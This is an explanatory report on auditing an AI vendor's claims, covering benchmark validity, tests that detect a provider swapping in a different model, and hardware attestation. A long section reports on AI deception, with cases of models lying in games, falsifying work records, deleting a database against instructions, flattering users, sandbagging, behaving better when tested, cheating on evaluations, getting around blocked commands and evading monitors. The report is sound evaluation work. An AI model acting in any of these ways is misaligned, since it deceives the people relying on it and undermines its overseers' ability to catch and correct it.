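| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, so its claim held up well this time. Copying another hospital's settings would still have been a mistake, because at Michigan a threshold of 37 would have missed many of the patients that a threshold of 14 catches. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, which a buyer could not learn from the AUROC alone.

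Most alerts were false at every site, largely because few visits involve sepsis. Of 1,000 visits at Michigan, 41 involve sepsis, and the model catches about 25 of them. It also raises false alarms for 17% of the other 959, or 163 visits, so about 25 of 188 alerts are correct. At MetroHealth, 1.8% of visits involve sepsis, so with the same error rates only about 6% of alerts would be correct. The actual share was higher because MetroHealth's false alarm rate was only 4%.

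The study can't show how the model performs without tuning. The alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look better than it is. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed noticeably after the new model arrived.

### Public benchmarks can mislead too

Vendors that have no figure for permit files may quote the underlying model's score on a public benchmark, a set of test problems that anyone can download. One of the most widely used is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and hidden automated tests check whether its repair works. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, assembled the set in 2024 with the help of software engineers who removed faulty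 problems.

OpenAI gave up on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test required a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so good repairs failed. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, 362 of which OpenAI didn't audit.

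OpenAI also found that models from three companies had seen some of the answers in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced the original repair. Remembered answers raise scores, while overly strict tests lower them by failing good work. A model that remembers the original repair can also pass an unfair test that a programmer who had not seen the repair would fail.

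OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented this benchmark as resistant to such contamination because it used code that models had not yet seen. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this set too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the problems were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken problems.

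Some of these passes were probably undeserved. The engineers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the problems checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' own change histories. OpenAI competes on these rankings, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but its own models also lose a flattering score if people stop using this one.

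The city's trial can go wrong in the same ways. An official may have rejected a plan because of something the architect said on the phone, and no reader of the file could know that. If the city publishes its decisions online, a model may have been trained on them or may look them up during the trial. The city can avoid this second problem by using files whose decisions it hasn't published yet.

To check the marking, the city should have officials re-examine the 18 files that the assistant got "wrong" and a random sample of the 182 successes. If they recheck only the 18, they may well find that the assistant was right about three of them, but the score can rise and not fall. OpenAI's first audit had this problem because it studied failures, and so could hardly find tests that were too easy.

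### Trials before the purchase

A trial on past files takes less effort, but a silent run is closer to real use. In a silent run, the assistant classifies applications as they arrive, nobody in the permit office sees its answers, and officials decide as usual. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to do at least this before they let a model influence care. The city would receive 3,000 applications in about three and a half months, of which 150 would be defective, enough to test the 2% limit. The applications are new, so no model can have learned the outcomes. The city needs a privacy agreement with the vendor first, because residents' plans will pass through the vendor's system before there is a service contract.

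Some governments have begun to test AI vendors' claims before full deployment. Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* describes an internal "sandbox" that Chile's national digital agency uses for this. The Partnership, which advises governments on purchasing, reports no results from the sandbox, so it is a precedent for testing but not yet evidence that testing leads to better purchases. In the same announcement, the Partnership concludes from Australia's experience that agencies should start with low-risk pilots.

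Chile's earlier attempt to write testing into its purchasing rules is better documented. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025), the public purchasing agency ChileCompra and GobLab, a university laboratory, developed standard bidding documents through two pilot purchases: a fraud model for the national health fund and a tool for judging the quality of outsourced legal defence. Many vendors, including large ones, were unfamiliar with the ethical requirements, and GobLab had to write guides for them.

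The standard documents became compulsory in December 2022, and Kaye (2024), in *When Purchasing AI, Chile’s Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples*, followed one agency that used them. The agency receives around 200,000 claims a year, many of them appeals over sick pay, and wanted a model to speed up processing. The rules required evaluations of accuracy, bias and transparency, but the results were part of the project's deliverables, so the agency seems to have received them only after choosing its vendor. Rodrigo Moya, who ran the project, said the scoring of bids gave too much weight to price and too little to vendors' ability and experience. ChileCompra withdrew the documents after a year because of a new procurement law and replaced them with optional guidance.

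Moya also worried that people would use a good test result to argue for removing humans from the decision. The permit office faces this risk. If the assistant passes a trial as a first reader whose work officials can correct, that doesn't show how well it would do alone.

### Testing again after an update

The trial result applies to the version the city tested, and vendors update their software. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study show one way to handle this. When they switched to the new model, they kept the old one running silently on the same patients, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two directly. The new version was better at all four sites.

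Running both versions on the same files and comparing them file by file can also detect smaller changes than comparing two separate scores. Suppose the updated assistant gets 174 of the 200 trial files right, down from 182. The intervals around these two results overlap, so the drop could look like chance. But suppose the two versions disagree on only 12 files, and the old version was right on 10 of them. If the versions were equally good, each would be right on about half of those 12 files, and the new one would be right on two or fewer only about 2% of the time. The retest takes little extra work if officials have already judged the 200 files, because they have nothing new to read.

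To do this, the city needs a contract that gives it notice before each update, a version number it can record, and access to the old version for a few weeks afterwards. It also needs files that the vendor hasn't seen, because every retest sends the same files through the vendor's system, and the vendor could tune the assistant to them, deliberately or not. The city can reduce this risk by holding back half of its files and adding new ones each year.

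Performance can also fall without any update, because the applications change. If officials read 20 randomly chosen files a week in full before they see the assistant's answer, the city gets about 1,000 new test cases a year, about 50 of them defective. This sample wouldn't reveal a small decline, but it would reveal a large one within a few months, including one caused by an update the vendor never mentioned.

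## Checking that the model supplied is the model sold

The permit vendor's second claim was that its assistant runs on a specific named model. The results of the city's trial on past files apply only to the model it tested, so this claim has to stay true for as long as the city uses the assistant. The city sees only the text the assistant returns. The vendor may not see much more, because it probably rents the model from the developer, a cloud company or a reseller through an API (an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's). Any company in this chain could answer with a different model and bill for the advertised one, which researchers call *model substitution*.

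### Why the text doesn't show which model wrote it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, and two different models can give identical answers.

Cai, Shi and colleagues tried the obvious checks in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (April 2025). When they asked models to identify themselves, the models gave at most the name of their family or developer, and answers about size or compression were right less than 5% of the time. A provider can also fake the answer with a hidden instruction. Models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba generally took on the false identity when told "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI". The researchers also switched off the randomness and compared several API services with copies of the models that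 they ran themselves. Across 100 questions the outputs never matched exactly, probably because providers use different software and because graphics chips don't repeat calculations perfectly.

A provider can save money in several ways:

- *Replacement*: it answers every request with a smaller or older model.
- *Compression*: it keeps the model but stores the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) with less precision, so that they need less memory. Engineers call this quantisation.
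- *Mixing*: it sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

Compression is hard to detect from a model's text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, but the classifiers told the 8-bit copies from the originals only about 50% of the time, which is chance. Similar classifiers had told different companies' models apart about 98% of the time. Test scores also barely changed, with Llama-3-70B getting 78.2% on a broad multiple-choice exam and its 8-bit copy getting 77.8%. Given these results, a city might not mind a compressed copy if the vendor discloses the compression and the price reflects it.

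Buyers sometimes get a different model from the one they paid for even when the vendor isn't trying to profit from the substitution. An overloaded service may pass requests to a less busy variant, and a badly configured one may load the wrong model.

### Which changes a provider may make

Honest providers also change how a model writes. They set its temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each token), penalise repetition, exclude unlikely tokens and add their own standing instructions, usually without documenting this. A test that compares a service with a single reference copy will detect these changes too. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, used a test called IRIS to compare pairs of providers that offered the same model. They found differences in 14 of 15 pairs and attribute them to compression and low-level software.

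Researchers disagree about which changes to a model count as substitution. Cai and colleagues count an 8-bit copy as a substitution. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, accept some 8-bit copies as ordinary service and treat providers of 4-bit copies as a special case. A contract that gives only the model's name doesn't settle which changes are allowed, so the city should also specify the version, the precision of the weights, the settings, and which of these the vendor may change without notice.

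### Comparing the service with a reference copy

The usual test sends the same questions to the service and to a reference copy of the model. Testers can run the reference themselves if the developer has published the weights. Otherwise they have to use the developer's own API. They then measure how much the two sets of answers differ and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, they flag the service.

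Mixing makes a substitute much harder to catch. Let *P* be the distribution of answers from the advertised model, *R* the distribution from the substitute, and *r* the share of requests that go to the substitute. The service's answers then follow

*Q* = (1 − *r*)*P* + *rR*, so *Q* − *P* = *r*(*R* − *P*).

The difference the tester can observe is *r* times the full difference. Random error in an average over *n* answers is proportional to 1/√*n*. For the smaller difference to stand out as clearly as the full one, the error must also be *r* times as large, which takes 1/*r*² times as many answers.

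Suppose the advertised model opens 50% of its permit summaries with the applicant's name, and a cheaper model opens 70% of them that way. The tester knows the 50% from a large reference sample. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a substitute. With a gap of *δ* between the two rates, it needs about 1.55/*δ*² requests. (The 1.55 is (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25, where 1.645 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome at 50%.)

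| Share sent to the cheaper model | Summaries that open with the name | Gap | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 20 points | about 40 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | about 155 |
| 10% | 52% | 2 points | about 3,900 |
| 5% | 51% | 1 point | about 15,500 |

Real tests use many features at once and need fewer requests, but the ratio between the rows stays about the same. This favours a provider that substitutes only some requests. Substituting 10% of them gives a tenth of the possible savings, but the tester needs a hundred times as many requests to detect it as to detect full substitution.

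Cai and colleagues saw the effect with *model equality testing*, a 2024 method that counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is no more often than it would flag an honest service.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues proposed a test that was usually more sensitive in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (June 2025). For each of 100 ordinary questions, the tester gets one answer from the service and 100 from the reference copy. The tester scores each answer by how far down its tokens appear in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, then ranks the service's score among the 100 reference scores. If the service runs the same model, these ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest across the questions. A substitute's ranks tend to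 bunch up in part of the range.

Zhu and colleagues simulated mixing at every share from none to all and averaged the detection rates. For 4-bit copies of three small models, the rank test averaged 39% to 64%, compared with 21% to 63% for model equality testing. Both methods missed 8-bit copies of two of the models almost entirely. The rank test also needs the model's weights, so it can't check a vendor that claims to use GPT or Claude.

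### Looking for answers that give the substitute away

The 1/*r*² rule applies to tests that average over all the answers. A tester can do better if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the advertised model almost never would. Suppose the substitute handles 10% of requests and half of its answers are of this kind. Then 5% of all answers reveal the substitution, and the chance of seeing none of them in *n* requests is 0.95^*n*, which falls below 5% at 59 requests. If the substitute handles only 5% of requests, the tester needs 119, about twice as many, whereas under the 1/*r*² rule the number would quadruple.

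IRIS checks which model is answering by asking for random digits and short random strings, because models differ in what they produce when asked for something random. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that it detected 30% mixing 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. That result covers only pairs of models whose answers differ enough for the method to work. Requests for random digits are also conspicuous, so a dishonest provider could recognise them and send them to the genuine model.

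*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether a service runs the advertised model by asking it about obscure facts. Most models know the common facts, and on very obscure ones a model guesses differently each time. The test therefore uses questions of intermediate obscurity, to which one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often answer differently. The tester collects between about 100 and 700 such questions for the advertised model, then asks them again to see how often the model contradicts its earlier answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 4.3% of its 681 questions. After allowing for uncertainty in that figure, the test flags a service that claims to run this model if its answers differ from the model's recorded ones on roughly 8% or more of the questions.

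Among 16 commercial models, the test detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class, and it raised no alarm in 16 checks of a model against itself. Those 16 checks rule out only false alarm rates above about 17%. Another 28 in September, also without an alarm, lower that limit to about 7%. When Fang and colleagues also varied the temperature and the standing instructions for five models, their test again detected every substitution and raised no false alarms in 30 checks. Model equality testing raised 29 and IRIS raised 6. Fang and colleagues ran these rival methods themselves and may not have used the best settings for them.

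KBF needs only API access, so it works for closed models, and one audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. However, if the developer's own API is the reference, the test can't detect whether the developer has changed the model. It also has trouble when only some requests go to a substitute model. In simulations, it reached a 95% detection rate only once the substitute's share of requests reached 15% to 34% for a cheap model, or 22% to 55% for a model of the same class.

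API-TAIL, published in October 2026, deals directly with permitted changes in settings. The tester needs the advertised model's weights and proceeds as follows:

1. It measures how surprising each answer from the service is to its own copy of the model.
2. It finds the temperature at which the answers as a whole look normal. This absorbs much of the effect of settings that alter every answer.
3. It counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and flags the service if there are more of them than any of 16 to 19 permitted configurations would normally produce. In the experiments this limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

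Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 answers, including answers from 26 apparently honest services that offered one of two open models. The false alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% for any service. To simulate mixing, they combined answers from cheaper models with answers from their own copy of the advertised one. The table gives detection rates for 200 requests when the advertised model is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

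| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), short answers | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family (Qwen3.8-Flash), short answers | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Previous release (Qwen3.6-27B), short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Previous release, long answers | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release from Alibaba's own platform, long answers | 0% | 0% | 7% |

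Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help in the last case. This is a serious gap, because an older release is an obvious substitute.

The researchers also gave the earlier tests the same allowance for permitted settings. With 200 requests and short answers, the rank test and model equality testing never detected a substitute model mixed in at 10%, because their alarm thresholds had to be high enough to tolerate every permitted configuration. The earlier tests may do better when the tester knows the provider's exact settings, which is another reason to put those settings in the contract.

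The 26 services count as honest because their documentation and a short check of their settings gave no reason for doubt. Nobody inspected their servers. A flag from API-TAIL also does not prove substitution. For example, one provider openly adds its own standing instructions, and the test flagged it in 79% of simulated audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

### What resellers supply

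The best evidence of substitution in the market concerns *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025 they tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a tool that asks fixed questions and matches the answers to known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers matched a model other than the advertised one. One service charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

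The 46% probably overestimates substitution for profit, even for these three services. In two of the 11 cases, the match was a larger and more expensive model than the one advertised (GPT-4o for GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 for GPT-5-mini). The supposed GLM-4-9B also scored only 2 to 8 points below GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which is hard to believe of such a small model. LLMmap gave false alarms in 3% of cases when Zhang and colleagues tested it on services whose models they knew, but in 5 of 16 checks by Fang and colleagues.

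In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API but about 37% through each of the three resellers, although LLMmap identified the right model every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers save money by cutting the reasoning the model does before it answers. If so, a buyer could get the promised model but less than half the accuracy it has through Google's API.

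Fang and colleagues tested 28 offers on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, two of which were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models. Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of substitution. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged the cheap version on five and the expensive one on only one. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, but they had only 24 cases to compare. Neither study shows how often official cloud providers substitute models.

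A city is unlikely to buy from a shadow API, but a small vendor under pressure to cut costs might. The contract can require the vendor to name every company between the assistant and the developer. The city could also ask the vendor to run the assistant through the city's own account with the developer, which removes any reseller. If the vendor keeps its own account, the city needs direct access to the same model service for testing, because a label of "complete" or "needs review" is too short for any of these methods. The tests should continue after the purchase and, like the trial files, be mixed in with ordinary work.

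### What hardware attestation proves

A provider that is willing to cooperate can offer stronger evidence than text. Some recent graphics chips from NVIDIA can run software in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that shields the program and its data from the machine's operator. The hardware can also sign a statement about what it has loaded, called an *attestation*. For a language model, a full check would work roughly like this:

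1. The provider publishes the program that runs the model, and the developer publishes a *hash* of the weights. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes.
2. When the server starts, the hardware records a hash of the program. The program then computes a hash of the weights and adds it to the record.
3. The city sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old statement.
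4. The hardware signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
5. The city checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hashes against the published ones.

The signed statement should also cover the key that encrypts the city's connection. Otherwise the provider could show the city an attested server and answer its requests from another one.

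The signature proves that genuine hardware loaded this program and these weights. This would expose substitutions that text-based tests often miss, because a compressed copy of the model has a different hash, and so does a program that forwards a tenth of the requests elsewhere. The slowdown looks modest. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model with and without the protection, and at 64 simultaneous requests the protection reduced total output by about 3% and delayed the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

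The buyer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the scheme fails if somebody steals a signing key or finds a flaw in the hardware. Somebody also has to read the published program, because the hash only shows that the server runs it, not what it does. According to Cai and colleagues, the main obstacle is that providers need suitable hardware and have to choose to offer attestation. Developers of closed models would also have to publish hashes of weights that outsiders can't examine.

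Even without a published hash, the city could record the hashes during its trial and require the same ones in every later attestation. Matching hashes would show that the assistant still runs on the model the city tested, but not whether that model is any good. A model that clears 40% of defective applications would still pass attestation. So would a model that had learned in training to behave well only when it recognises a test, because its weights would have the same hash in the trial and in later use.

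## Deception by AI systems

The permit vendor's fourth claim was that its assistant truthfully reports what it has done with each application. Attestation can't support this claim, because a model with exactly the promised weights can still record a flood-map check that never took place. AI systems may also invent evidence, agree with whatever the user already believes, give reasons for an answer that are not how they reached it, underperform on purpose, or behave better when they recognise a test. Developers seldom teach these behaviours deliberately. They tend to appear when training rewards something close to what developers wanted, and misleading people earns the same reward.

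### Early cases from games

Some of the first clear examples of deception by AI systems came from games. Park, Goldstein and colleagues collected them in a 2023 survey, *AI Deception*, which shares its title with a later survey by Chen and colleagues. Their main case is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful", but Park and colleagues found deception in its game transcripts. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England to defend it, and then told Germany that England had been fooled and the attack could begin. After a ten-minute outage, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Betrayal helps players win *Diplomacy*, so false promises were useful to a system that Meta had optimised to win.

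Park and colleagues also report that GPT-4, a general-purpose model, persuaded a worker to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight. In a critique of such research, *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and operated the website for the model. GPT-4 still wrote the lie, but the researcher's help makes the episode weaker evidence that the model would have thought of the plan alone.

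### Reporting work that never happened

Office software has no opponent to beat, but it is trained to get high scores from a grader. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may see the final report but not all the work behind it.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a record that lists every required check, 0 for one that admits the flood map was offline, and −1 for one in which it notices a false entry. If it notices a share *c* of false entries, a false record scores (1 − *c*) − *c* = 1 − 2*c* points on average, which is more than the honest record scores if the grader catches fewer than half. If the honest record scored half a point, the false one would score higher only if the grader caught fewer than a quarter. The developer can therefore reduce the incentive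 to falsify records by checking more closely or by giving credit for admitting failure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of whether models misreport their work. Both compare GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first, OpenAI chose coding tasks that tend to provoke false reports, such as claims to have finished or verified something, and Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. In the second, the task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour, so neither shows how often the models do this in everyday use.

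One widely reported case involved Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software for customers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, wrote that the agent had deleted his live database after he told it to change nothing. He said it had also filled a database with invented people and told him that the deleted data couldn't be restored, though he then restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test data from live data. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts. The false statement about restoring the data may have been an error, since it had no obvious benefit. The invented people fit the grading problem better, because they could make unfinished software appear to work.

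### Invented evidence

A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and nothing in its training text distinguishes a real footnote from a convincing fake. Later training can make this worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that if a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores higher on average by guessing.

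Chen and colleagues do not count hallucinations as deception, and they recommend different remedies for the two. Better data and models reduce hallucination, but deception often appears as models become more capable, and detecting it requires tests designed to provoke it.

False output from an AI system can cost a buyer money whether or not the system is deceptive. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report on welfare compliance to a government department for about A$440,000. The academic Christopher Rudge found that it cited publications that don't exist and quoted a passage that was not in the court judgment it named. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI model, though the firm did not say the model had caused the errors. Nothing suggests a deceptive strategy in this case.

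### Flattering the user

People who rate a model's answers sometimes prefer answers that match their own views, and training on these ratings teaches the model to agree with users. Park and colleagues cite research in which models mirrored the user's stance on ethical questions. In related research, models repeated popular misconceptions more often when the user seemed less educated, which would matter if the permit office let residents ask the assistant questions.

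In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. A vendor that tunes its product on customers' ratings could repeat this mistake. In the permit office, an official who types "this plan looks fine, doesn't it?" may get her own opinion back, so the assistant should classify each file before it receives any official's opinion.

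### Reasons that did not produce the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers added a hint about the right answer to multiple-choice questions, for instance by hiding it in the question's metadata. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. Park and colleagues report an experiment in which a model explained at length why it suspected a particular person of a crime, although measurements showed that race had determined its choice.

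Training usually rewards the answer, so a model's explanation need not match the process that produced that answer. Rewarding models for reasoning that looks clean can be worse. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which monitoring the chain of thought for signs of cheating seemed to teach models to leave those signs out.

The city can test the assistant's stated reasons without reading its reasoning. Suppose the assistant sends an application to an official, citing the lack of a second exit on the plan. The city can resubmit one copy with a second exit added and another with only the district changed. If adding the exit makes no difference but changing the district does, the stated reason was not the real one. The city would need to repeat this on a few dozen files, since a model can give different answers to the same file by chance.

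### Underperforming on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues review, researchers instructed a model to answer incorrectly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it did so. In another experiment, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the questions right. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform.

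In both experiments, the instructions gave the models a reason to sandbag, so the results show that models can sandbag but are much weaker evidence about whether they would do so unprompted. Training could teach a model to sandbag if high scores led to an outcome that the rest of its training discouraged. Sandbagging is mainly a problem for assessors who need to know the worst a model can do. It is less of a concern for the permit office, which needs the assistant to do well and would reject one that sandbagged in the trial.

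### Behaving better when tested

A vendor gains more from a system that does well in the trial and worse afterwards than from one that does the reverse. Park and colleagues give an early example from evolving computer programs. A researcher removed the variants that reproduced too fast in a test, and the surviving programs had evolved to stay inactive in the test and reproduce quickly elsewhere. This happened without any program understanding the test, because selection removed only the variants that misbehaved while the researcher was looking. Training can likewise remove only the misbehaviour that developers see in a language model. Modern models have also learned from many texts about AI testing and practised on many artificial tasks, so they can often tell when a situation looks staged.

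A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined how this *test recognition* affects training against deception. The researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against such actions before acting, then tested them in more than 180 situations that differed from those in training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

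Some of this improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers altered the models' written reasoning so that it no longer identified the situation as a test, and rarer when they strengthened that recognition. In a separate experimental run, the share of cases in which the reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. These figures do not describe the two trained models, but they show how much recognition can grow during development.

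If a model recognises some tests and never misreports in them, testing underestimates its rate of false reports. Let *m* be the rate of false reports when the model does not recognise a test, and *s* the share of test runs that it recognises. The tester observes a rate of (1 − *s*)*m*, so the true rate, *m*, is the observed rate divided by 1 − *s*. This is twice the observed rate if *s* is 50%, and a hundred times the observed rate if *s* is 99%.

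In Apollo's later tests of Astra, which OpenAI summarises in the system card, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. If recognising the test prevented misbehaviour in about half of the runs, the true rate would be about 0.34%, still far below Sol's. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and it may recognise tests most often in the situations that would tempt it to misbehave. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence either way.

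A model that recognises a test as a simulation can also look worse, because it may do things there that it would not do in a real office.

### A test score that depended on the treatment of cheating

A system can also mislead testers by getting the right result in a way they had ruled out. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI models, encountered this in June when evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's method, which is to give a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from minutes to a day and estimate the length of task the model completes half the time, called its *50% time horizon*. This length is the time people need, not the time the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes.

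Sol often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
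|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Buyers should ask how a benchmark counted cheating, since a vendor could truthfully advertise either "11 hours" or "over 270 hours" for the same model.

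METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI had reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found Sol's visible faults partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and shared them. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection.

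### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has fewer visible faults than Sol. To estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both models redo the last step of each, with another model simulating the software tools. A monitoring program graded any misbehaviour by severity. It flagged serious misbehaviour, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). It flagged less serious misbehaviour, such as overstating confidence or claiming success too soon, in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's.

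The lower-severity figure may matter more to a buyer, because Astra received such a flag in about one task in seven. The monitor will have made mistakes, and the work of OpenAI's employees differs from that of a permit office, but these were real tasks that nobody had designed to provoke misbehaviour.

The comparison with Sol is less certain. OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the models' chains of thought, and it reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning. OpenAI also found signs that Astra recognised it was being tested in 9.6% of its replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

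Astra also did better in tests of what the models did, regardless of what they wrote in their reasoning. In one test, after a second model blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In another, after a warning or a denied request, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra's improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is hard to establish.

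OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's *monitorability*, the extent to which OpenAI's monitors can detect misbehaviour, is lower than Sol's. Astra succeeded when researchers instructed it to underperform without being noticed, and it could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

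Astra also has more control over what appears in its chain of thought. Earlier OpenAI research found that such control decreases with further training and was unlikely to be a major risk for monitoring. In Astra, however, it grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI as "deeply worried" by the trend, because chain-of-thought monitoring currently has no good substitute.

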